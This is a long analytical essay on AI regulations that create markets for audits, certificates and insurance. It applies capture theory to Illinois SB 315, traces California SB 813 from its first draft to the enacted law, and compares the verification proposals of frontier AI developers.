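# When Industry Asks for AI Regulation That Creates a Market

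## What it means to ask for a rule that creates a market

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to hire an outside auditor every year to check their safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for the audits, endorsed the bill, and several technology trade groups opposed it, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recounts in *Show Your Work* (2026).

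A rule creates a market when it gives companies a legal reason to buy something they would otherwise buy less of or not at all. In AI policy, the product is usually an audit, a certificate or an insurance policy. An audit here means an examination by an outside party against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Audits, testing and certification together make up assurance, the business of checking claims about a product or company so that others can rely on them. The customers are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the people who ask for these rules would sell the product, and others would gain in less obvious ways, so legislators often hear the argument for safety from people with money at stake.

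### Four ways to make a market

The simplest rule that creates a market is a purchase mandate, a legal duty to buy a product. The product can be an audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that the auditor under the Illinois law must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, assess its internal controls and identify any material departures. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how algorithm auditing, for years an academic project, had already become a legal mandate in Europe with the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The product can also be insurance. In 1927, Massachusetts became the first state to make automobile liability cover compulsory, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens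 to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS.

A licence to sell restricts supply. Only sellers approved by the state may offer the product, or only their product counts in law. A mandate can exist without such a licence. Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for its AI auditors, which is the main criticism in CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* California legislators have considered a mild version of licensing. Under that bill, a state agency would enrol AI auditors and publish a list of them, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Another California bill, SB 813, would recognise independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems with government approval. The non-profit Fathom sponsors SB 813, according to the California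 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

A safe harbour protects a company, typically from lawsuits, if the company has met a stated condition. When that condition is a purchase, the law rewards buying without requiring it. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026, is structured as a safe harbour. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit suits over harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, provided the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Those conditions do not require anyone to buy anything, but the same clause would create a market for certificates if a purchased certificate replaced the published reports as a condition.

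The fourth way is to limit what insurers can lose. Insurers need to know roughly how bad the worst case is, and for generative AI they don't. According to an industry assessment that CSIS cites, the technology fails three standard tests of insurability outright, including the one for maximum possible loss. A cap on liability limits the loss, and so does a public backstop, in which a government promises to pay whatever exceeds a certain level. The United States created a backstop for nuclear operators in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up Pool Re for terrorism in 1993. Private insurers were willing to write the cover only once a government had agreed to absorb the extreme losses. Taxpayers then carry part of the risk, and an insurance-industry coalition that broadly favours government involvement has warned that the American terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy.

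### The public case

The case for such rules rests on four premises, and they are not equally secure.

The case for such a rule begins with the claim that the harm falls on outsiders. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that a frontier model could cause mass casualties by helping someone develop a bioweapon. Most of the dead would be neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. Cristian Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that a large enough catastrophe would leave an AI company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed and so not fully deterred by them. He adds that a serious accident at one laboratory would bring a public backlash against all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so each company gains from the others' caution and would rather not pay for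 its own.

The next claim is that buyers cannot observe safety. The decisions that make a model more or less dangerous happen inside a few companies. CSIS observes that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, or whether the controls those clients report exist. If customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will not pay the careful one more, so it earns no return on what it spends on safety.

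Together, these two should make voluntary demand for checking too small, since the developer pays the whole bill for an audit and strangers receive much of the benefit. Some demand does exist. Trout describes start-ups competing to insure AI products because business customers distrust young vendors. CSIS puts the limit on their policies at $25 million to $50 million per client, while the lawsuits already run into billions. This roughly fits the theory, in that customers pay to protect themselves but hardly anyone pays to protect third parties. The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a dedicated market would develop as it did for cyber risk. If they are right, a mandate adds less than its sponsors suppose, though cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature.

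The last premise, that a rule will supply what the market does not, is the weakest. Requiring companies to buy audits does not ensure that competent auditors exist. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told Illinois legislators that frontier-model audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the audit duty starts only in 2028 and that the law would draw expertise into the field. This addresses the lack of auditors better than the lack of methods. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), effective assessment remains an open technical problem, and it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to measure. A mandate will raise spending on audits, but it may not improve safety.

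Someone can also accept the first two premises of the public case and still prefer a remedy other than a purchased product. The Future of Life Institute starts from the same facts and asks for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if no one can prove negligence. A government could also employ its own inspectors.

### The private-interest account

Economists long used this kind of argument to explain why regulation exists, saying that governments step in to correct market failures. George Stigler (1971) argued instead, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it.

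Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help with substitutes and complements (butter producers want less margarine and more bread), and fixed prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because an industry has to share a subsidy with everyone who enters the trade to collect it. His example was American oil refiners. Import quotas cost the public $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners would have claimed part of it. A licence to sell is a form of control over entry. A purchase mandate is help with complements, because it ties the auditor's product to somebody else's.

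Stigler's most vivid evidence concerned the limits that every state put on truck size and weight in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But any public-spirited highway engineer would accept good roads as a reason for looser limits, so even in Stigler's own test, the same rule had both public and private reasons behind it.

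Stigler argued that a small group can get its way in a democracy because a rule that costs each voter a few dollars is not worth the time it takes to learn about, while the people who gain from it will happily spend money on persuasion and campaigns. But he added that a small occupation that works for one industry with few employers will have difficulty getting a licensing law, because those employers can organise against it. Auditors of frontier models have few customers, and those customers are rich. On Stigler's reasoning, the auditors should seldom win a mandate by themselves, so when one does pass, the question is why their customers went along. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, Capitol News Illinois reported, and both came out in favour of the mandate.

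In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle (1983) explained how a private interest and a moral cause come to support the same law. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He named the pattern after the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws out of conviction, and bootleggers support them because the closures remove their competition. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer. The theory is crude, as Yandle himself said in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but it usefully draws attention to how the two groups can agree on a law and still disagree about its details. A Baptist who wants less drinking should also want the police to raid illegal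 stills, which a bootlegger does not want. Likewise, a safety campaigner and a seller of audits can both want an audit mandate but disagree about how hard the audit should be to pass.

Private interest at its worst is usually called regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Under Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's demanding definition, which the New Rambler Review quotes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and brought it about. By that standard, a company has not captured regulation just by lobbying for a rule it will profit from, because someone still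 has to show that the public lost.

AI still offers good conditions for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's advantage in information over its regulators. That advantage is also part of the public-interest case for regulation, so requests are hard to judge. The secrecy that makes an outside check valuable also helps the companies shape it.

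Later scholars have softened Stigler's thesis. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary still recommends reading it, but puts overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Moss and Carpenter find that newer evidence does not support the old view that powerful firms always buy their regulators. The economist Sam Peltzman accepted Stigler's insight, but not as an absolute rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the expense more easily than a small innovator. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and many smaller banks left the business.

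### Why the text matters more than the motive

A rule's merit depends on how it affects people, not on the motive of whoever proposed it. Trout notes that car insurers lobbied for airbag mandates, and airbags protect drivers regardless of what the insurers hoped to save on claims. Opponents of a rule have interests too. A trade group that fights an audit mandate represents companies that may have to pay for the audits. Most participants on both sides of the Illinois debate had a financial stake, so rejecting arguments for that reason alone would leave few to consider on either side.

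Knowing a writer's motive can help readers decide which claims to examine most closely. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance. He discloses this at the top of his article and adds that he finished the underlying research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. Readers don't need to trust him to accept that a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims, but his confidence that insurers can price and reduce AI risk requires more trust, because his employer's business depends on it.

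In November 2021 the New York City Council voted 38 to 4 to bar employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit. Pymetrics, a start-up that made such tools, had lobbied for the bill, which favoured firms that already published fairness audits, as Matt O'Brien (2021) reported in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, said that the technology could do a lot of harm without more transparency, and she may well have been right. But the bill covered bias by race or gender, not age or disability, and capped fines at $1,500 per violation. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the standard weak and vague, and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich thought its requirements very easy to meet. A firm that already published audits had a reason to want them required, but much less reason to want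 a stricter standard.

Three kinds of groups often ask for such rules, and each cares about different clauses. Those who would sell the product care about who may sell it and how much of it the law requires. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional audit firms could standardise algorithm auditing until the more ambitious methods disappear.

Support for such a rule is more puzzling when it comes from companies that would have to buy the required service. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. This was the first time it had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A buyer can have a respectable reason to support a rule that binds everyone, because it removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful alone. The buyer may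 also hope that a clean audit will help it in court, or that a mild rule now will prevent a harsher one later.

Some companies that neither sell nor buy the product would still gain from a rival's costs, as the railways did from limits on trucks. If a fixed cost weighs more on smaller or newer firms, the rule strengthens the established ones, an effect known as entrenchment. A company can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI would pay for audits under the FRONTIER Act and could also gain if a challenger found them harder to afford, although that gain is limited because the audit requirement applies to the largest companies.

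Four checks follow from all this, and they apply to any request, whoever makes it.

1. Who gains, and how? The answer should name the sellers, the buyers and the buyers' rivals, and trace each gain to a particular clause.
2. Does the product reduce harm? Sales figures cannot settle this, since a mandate produces sales whether or not the product works.
3. Does the seller lose by being lenient? An insurer that covers a careless developer may have to pay the claims. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may lose the client by being strict.
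4. Whom does the rule shut out? They may be developers that cannot afford the product, or competent checkers that cannot get a licence to supply it.

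## Reading a request closely: California's SB 813 from draft to law

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private bodies that would certify AI systems as safe. Legislators amended the plan seven times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions, votes and committee analyses.

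To see what market a bill would create, it helps to check each version for what the customer buys, what the customer gets in return, who approves sellers, and who can remove bad ones. These details are usually in separate clauses. In SB 813, nearly all of them changed, some in the last week before the final vote.

### Private regulators under a public licence

The bill grew out of a proposal to let private organisations do part of a regulator's work. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Under their scheme, the government chooses the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose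 which. Because the regulators compete for customers, they have a reason to look for cheaper and better ways of checking them. The government watches the results and can take away a regulator's licence. The scheme depends on this oversight, because otherwise a regulator could most easily win customers by asking little of them.

Dean Ball's version, which he calls private governance, makes the purchase voluntary. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball had advised the White House on AI and later became a policy fellow at Fathom, the bill's sponsor. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reports that he helped come up with the idea.

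Hadfield and Clark's scheme combines a licence to sell with a purchase mandate. Ball's combines a licence with a safe harbour, as SB 813 originally did.

### March 2025: a certificate that could end a lawsuit

The text of 26 March 2025 required California's Attorney General to designate at least one "multistakeholder regulatory organization", or MRO. An applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit AI systems, deal with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and get developers to disclose incidents. The Attorney General would judge the plan, the applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry. A designation lasted three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it earlier on any of five grounds, including that a certified system had caused significant harm.

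For certified systems, the bill offered an affirmative defence, a legal argument that defeats a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. The defence covered any claim for personal injury or property damage caused by the system, unless the defendant had committed intentional misconduct. This went further than Ball's paper. A developer could use the defence even when its own carelessness had caused the harm, and so could a company that had only bought the system and used it.

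The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the first hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this near-total immunity. In its main example, a developer gets a self-driving application certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either company liable, and the bill's only penalty would be that the certifier might lose its designation. The fleet owner would even have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that knows of a danger is easier to accuse of intending the harm.

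The committee also expected the certifiers to become lenient, because they would compete for developers' business and a lower standard attracts clients. The bill gave the Attorney General no particular way to monitor them apart from their annual reports and each organisation's audit of its own independence. The bill's findings instead predicted a race to the top, in which certified companies gain an advantage over their rivals.

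Which prediction is right depends on why developers want the certificate. A strict certifier is more useful to developers who want to impress customers who care about safety. But the March text attached the same defence to every certificate, so a lenient certifier is just as good for developers who want protection in court. The defence therefore made the committee's prediction more likely to come true.

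### The sponsor as a possible seller

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself. Fathom estimated that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to qualify. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute was unsure whether any organisation in the United States could qualify, except perhaps Fathom.

This is a plain case of a seller asking for a market, which makes two of the bill's clauses worth reading closely. The Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO, even if no applicant met the requirements, as the coalition complained. The Attorney General also could not modify an applicant's plan. Both clauses would suit an organisation that expected to apply, but they also have innocent explanations. A certification scheme needs a certifier, and this one was based on the idea that outside experts know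 more about AI than the Attorney General's office does.

The small number of qualified sellers also complicates the committee's case. A certifier with no rivals has nobody to undercut, so a race to the bottom is less likely. But it would still have to persuade developers to opt in, and it would have more power over prices and standards than one with many competitors.

Fathom's account of its funding addresses part of the suspicion. On the web page that carries its *Open Letter*, in which scholars endorse the bill, Fathom describes itself as an independent non-profit funded by philanthropists and says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI laboratories. If that is accurate, Fathom has no shareholders to enrich, and it did not lobby with money from the companies that would have received the legal protection.

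But a certifier that charged developers fees for its work could still truthfully say that it took no corporate donations. Non-profits can also want income, staff and authority, and deciding which AI systems get legal protection would give them a great deal of authority. The statement therefore counts against the crudest explanation of Fathom's motives, but it doesn't settle whether the bill gave certifiers too much power.

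### The argument over the safe harbour

The bill had opponents both inside and outside industry. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. Both objected that the scheme left the industry out. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, objected to the legal defence. So did the coalition, which gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane while its certified developer escapes liability.

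Supporters argued that the public would give up some lawsuits over accidents in exchange for fewer accidents. A group of academics and civil society experts told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. They said private experts could update their standards faster, and legal clarity would encourage companies to meet them. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios that certified companies would meet a higher standard of care than the rest of the industry, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

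The most useful argument in the file is the consumer lawyers' reply that courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. If a certifier sets demanding standards, a developer that meets them can say so in court and will probably benefit. If the standards are poor, injured people should not lose their claims because of them. So the defence makes the most difference when the certifier's standards are poor.

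Even a careful company can spend years in court or lose before an unsympathetic jury, so legal certainty has some value to it. The bill's findings relied on that value when they claimed that lower litigation risk encourages investment. But a complete defence has a serious drawback, because it gives the same certainty to careless companies that hold a certificate.

The size of the harm also matters. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a catastrophe whose damages the developer could not pay, so giving up part of that threat in exchange for real checks beforehand might be a good trade. But a large company can pay damages for a single road death, which gives it a financial reason to prevent one. The March text did not distinguish between the two. It applied to ordinary injuries from any certified AI application, where liability works best and a safe harbour harms the public most.

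### From immunity to no legal protection

McNerney agreed to amendments at the hearing on 29 April 2025, and the committee passed the bill by 10 votes to none. The new text replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care until someone produced admissible evidence that it hadn't. This was a large concession, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to show carelessness anyway, and the presumption therefore helps the developer fairly little. The presumption also covered only developers, so the fleet owner in the committee's example would have lost its protection.

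The same amendments clarified that an MRO would certify particular models and applications, not whole companies. They also directed the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules requiring certifiers to report on their boards and donors and disclose their revenue from certification.

Despite these changes, the bill did not advance that year. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May 2025 after staff warned of unknown and possibly significant costs for the Department of Justice and the courts. In October, Freedman told Axios that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection. He also said he expected similar bills in other states.

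The 5 January 2026 version included no legal protection. It renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and transferred the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Commissioners could not work for an AI developer or own shares in one except through a fund, and they had to wait a year after leaving the commission before taking a job with an IVO.

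An IVO would still certify systems, but the certificate would no longer protect anyone in court. TechNet now reasonably objected that the framework "lacks clear incentives". Voluntary demand for checking is weak, and few developers will pay for a certificate that offers only a good reputation. The bill left one other possible source of demand, because the commission was to recommend requirements for the AI that state agencies buy, and an agency could in principle insist on certified products. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

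### Who writes the standard, and who sits on the commission

The next rewrite, on 16 June 2026, changed the product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the commission would now publish two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would test whether an AI system met California law, and an advanced safety standard would test whether it went substantially beyond it. IVOs would assess systems against the advanced standard, so the committee described them as "super-auditors".

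Having the state write the standard was the best safeguard against a race to the bottom in any version of the bill. In the earlier versions, each certifier proposed its own definition of acceptable risk in a plan that the state could not modify. If the state writes the standard, certifiers can still apply it loosely, but they can no longer attract clients by adopting an easier one.

On the other hand, the industry gained influence over the body that would write the standard. The bill no longer barred commissioners with ties to AI companies, and it gave two of the seven seats to representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. This partly answered the complaint that industry had no voice, but it also let the regulated companies help decide what counted as safe.

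The June version of the bill gave a third seat to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses accountants, or a delegate. Amendments after the July hearing gave it instead to a practising accountant who would represent the profession and had experience of providing assurance services for AI. They also added professional accountancy bodies to the organisations whose standards the commission had to consider. A practising accountant with this experience may well know more about AI assurance than a licensing official, but belongs to a profession that might sell the audits and has more to gain from a standard that suits accountants.

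The July amendments also restored a small legal benefit. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a published standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is close to what the consumer lawyers had said courts could already do. By then, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed neither the lawyers nor the children's advocates as opponents. It still listed TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, which objected to a separate Californian system and to a seven-member commission that would need expertise in every industry that uses AI.

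### Two days in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis estimated that the commission and its standards would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. The 24 August version removed the commission from the bill, along with both tiers of standards and the accountant's seat. It gave the commission's remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

Under that version, an IVO could not have "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Two days later, another amendment to McNerney's bill removed the word "financial" from the rule. The text of 26 August lets an IVO accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

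A ban on financial dependence would have been difficult in practice, because if developers cannot pay for assessments, the money must come from the state, donors or a common fund. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 had suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. The final rule prevents the simplest kind of corruption, a bonus for a good result. An IVO still has an incentive to please developers to win repeat business, a problem familiar from credit ratings.

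Even an official summary can obscure a change of this kind. The Assembly's analysis of the 26 August text, which CalMatters reproduces, first states that the bill requires IVOs to be "financially independent", and later correctly notes that they may take fees from the companies they assess. A legislator who read only the opening would have misunderstood how IVOs make money.

The August amendments also removed accountants from the list of people the agency should consult. But they redefined an AI audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The new definition describes work that accounting firms already know how to do.

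On 30 August, four days after the fee rule took its final form, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate accepted the changes by 37 to 0. The Senate's last analysis listed three supporters, Anthropic, Encode and Fathom, and one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. Because the list was so short and was checked so soon after the last amendment, it is weak evidence that everyone else had come to accept the bill.

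### What the act requires

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, the version that became law, below a summary that still describes a commission the act does not create. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

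*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, accurately calls the framework voluntary. It also claims that the act establishes independent evaluations of AI, which somewhat overstates what the act does. The act establishes a way for the state to approve evaluators, but evaluations will happen only if someone wants them.

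| Version | What the developer buys | What the buyer gets | Who approves the seller | Who can remove the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | A certificate of heightened care from an MRO | A complete defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Attorney General, for three years | Attorney General, including after significant harm from a certified system |
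| 1 May 2025 | A certificate for a particular model or application | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, for developers only | Attorney General, for three years | Attorney General, on the same grounds |
| 5 January 2026 | A certificate from an IVO | No legal protection | New state commission, for three years | The commission, including after material harm from a verified system |
| 16 June and 2 July 2026 | An audit against a minimum or an advanced standard | Proof of exceeding the minimum; from July, an audit is relevant in court | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | Not specified; the commission writes the procedures |
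| Act of 9 September 2026 | A voluntary audit or assessment | An audit is relevant in court but not conclusive | Government Operations Agency, with no fixed term | The agency, under procedures due by 1 January 2028 |

The clause about courts may create more demand for audits than its mild wording suggests. The Business Software Alliance warned that it could lead everyone to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary. Once a court treats an audit as a sign of care, a company without one may worry about looking careless, even though the act creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. The Alliance also complained that the clause relies on "identified standards" without defining them. With the commission gone, no public body is responsible for writing those standards. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they are good enough.

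It is also unclear how much the clause helps IVOs. In its letter of support, Anthropic distinguished audits, which examine a company's internal controls, from the work of IVOs, which can test the models themselves. The clause about courts mentions only an audit. A developer that pays for a thorough technical test of a dangerous model may therefore be less sure of getting legal credit than one that pays for a review of its procedures.

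### Where the request gave way

The developers' reward changed first and shrank most. It was the easiest part of the bill to attack because the committee could describe a dead pedestrian whose family had no claim. Removing it also made state approval worth much less to Fathom as a seller, since customers would have little reason to buy. If Fathom had wanted only the income from certificates, it would have had good reason to abandon the bill in January 2026, yet it still supported the bill in August. That support fits Fathom's account of itself as an organisation that wants independent checking to exist, but it would also fit a seller willing to wait for demand.

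Demand may well come from other laws. Illinois already requires annual audits, and the FRONTIER Act would do so nationally. CIO Dive reports that a companion bill, AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic called SB 813 a simple but important step and said more work remained to require developers to have independent experts evaluate their safeguards. Supporters who share this view want the state to approve evaluators first and require developers to use them later.

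That order makes the less noticeable deletions important. Under the March 2025 and January 2026 versions, the state could remove a certifier because a system it had approved caused serious harm. The act's list of matters to consider before removing an IVO includes conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, but not harm from a system the IVO has assessed, though the agency may add it. Designations no longer expire after three years. The early versions also required annual reports on the overall results of certification and on whether developers had made the corrections certifiers demanded. An IVO's annual report now covers its methods, changes in its governance and funding, and changes to its application, so the legislature will not learn from it how often the IVO finds fault with a client.

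These weaker controls are easier to accept under the present act, because a lenient IVO cannot take away anyone's right to sue. But they leave out most of the last step in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which the government judges private regulators by their results. A later bill could, in a single sentence referring to SB 813, require developers to hire a designated IVO or protect those who hire one from lawsuits. Unless that bill also changed the rules on removal and reporting, the IVOs would gain captive customers but remain under controls written for a voluntary scheme.

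## Comparing what developers, auditors and accountants ask for

SB 813 gives California a way to approve AI evaluators, but it doesn't require any company to hire one. Whether a large market develops depends partly on the developers who would pay for evaluations and the professions that would carry them out. Both groups have stated in writing what they want.

Requests from developers, auditors and accountants vary in strength. Some groups want a purchase mandate. Others want recognition, meaning the state accepts their work as a valid check even if nobody has to buy one. The mildest request is for standards alone, which are published criteria that companies and auditors can use.

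Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ more on independent verification than Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, has suggested. Its June 2026 essay, *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, said that all three companies were converging on the idea.

### What the developers would accept

In March 2024 Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some third-party testing of widely used AI models, but it did not yet ask for a mandate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 the company had changed its position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a qualified third party should test every model above a certain size, and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. He compared this to US aircraft regulation.

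Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a policy framework released with the essay. The duties would fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review, which must state whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's main conclusions about risk. The evaluator could publish almost anything except confidential information, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

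This is a demanding mandate, but the framework supports a power to block releases less firmly than Amodei's essay does. Anthropic wants such a power to exist "ultimately" and offers several options for it. Under one, an agency could forbid a developer to release further models after an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under a more cautious version, the agency would first have to sue. Legislators could also begin with something lighter. A legislator who cites Anthropic in support of a power to block should therefore specify which version.

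Anthropic's most obvious gain is that its rivals would have to do what it already does. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company has let the British and American government testing institutes and the non-profit METR evaluate its models. A legal duty to allow evaluation would therefore add less to its costs than to those of a developer that allows none. But Anthropic left out some clauses that would have benefited it. It says that compliance should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour. It also says that a government agency would ideally do the evaluator's job and might one day replace private evaluators, which would end the market that the mandate creates.

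In a statement about its donation to the advocacy group Public First Action, Anthropic called its framework the strongest policy proposal so far from any frontier laboratory or policymaker. The framework does go further than the proposal from Anthropic's main competitor on the power to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes three checks. Every year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to examine whether it had complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. The most capable developers would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Finally, once CAISI had the staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models itself before release.

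CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The deadline would protect companies from an agency that stalls, but it would also let cuts to CAISI's budget weaken the check on every developer.

Fathom judges OpenAI's version the weakest because developers would hire their own auditor. Fathom would prefer government-licensed evaluators who are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The criticism is fair for the annual audit, but it overlooks the certified assessors in OpenAI's version. Fathom also overstates the contrast with Anthropic, which would have developers hire their own evaluators too. Anthropic describes licensing as something to explore and says agencies could assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.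 The two companies differ more on what happens after a bad result.

OpenAI would gain most from two clauses that have little to do with auditing. It wants a federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, so it would face one set of rules. Anthropic would accept only a narrow override, and only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. The safety argument for this is good, but the rule would also reserve government customers for developers who had been through the evaluation.

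OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Two months earlier, it had supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The two positions are compatible because the bill attached conditions to the protection, but opposing only "blanket" safe harbors still allows OpenAI to support many more limited protections.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated critique, points out that the lack of settled audit methods is a problem for the blueprint too. If audits become mandatory before the methods are settled, the first few will help define what an audit is, and developers will be the customers for them.

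OpenAI widened its support in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, endorsed three bills on the company's behalf: SB 813; AB 1405, the Californian bill on AI auditors; and SB 1119, which would require independent audits of companion chatbots to protect children. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of these bills before, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. When he endorsed the bills, the legislature had already passed them, and Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day. An endorsement at that stage can encourage a governor to sign, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have accepted a stricter text.

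Google DeepMind has asked for much less. Its head of frontier policy, Owen Larter, argued on a podcast in June for "a fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach to governance". This counts only as a request for standards, because a company could hold that view and still oppose any duty to hire a verifier. Fathom, however, takes it as another step towards independent verification.

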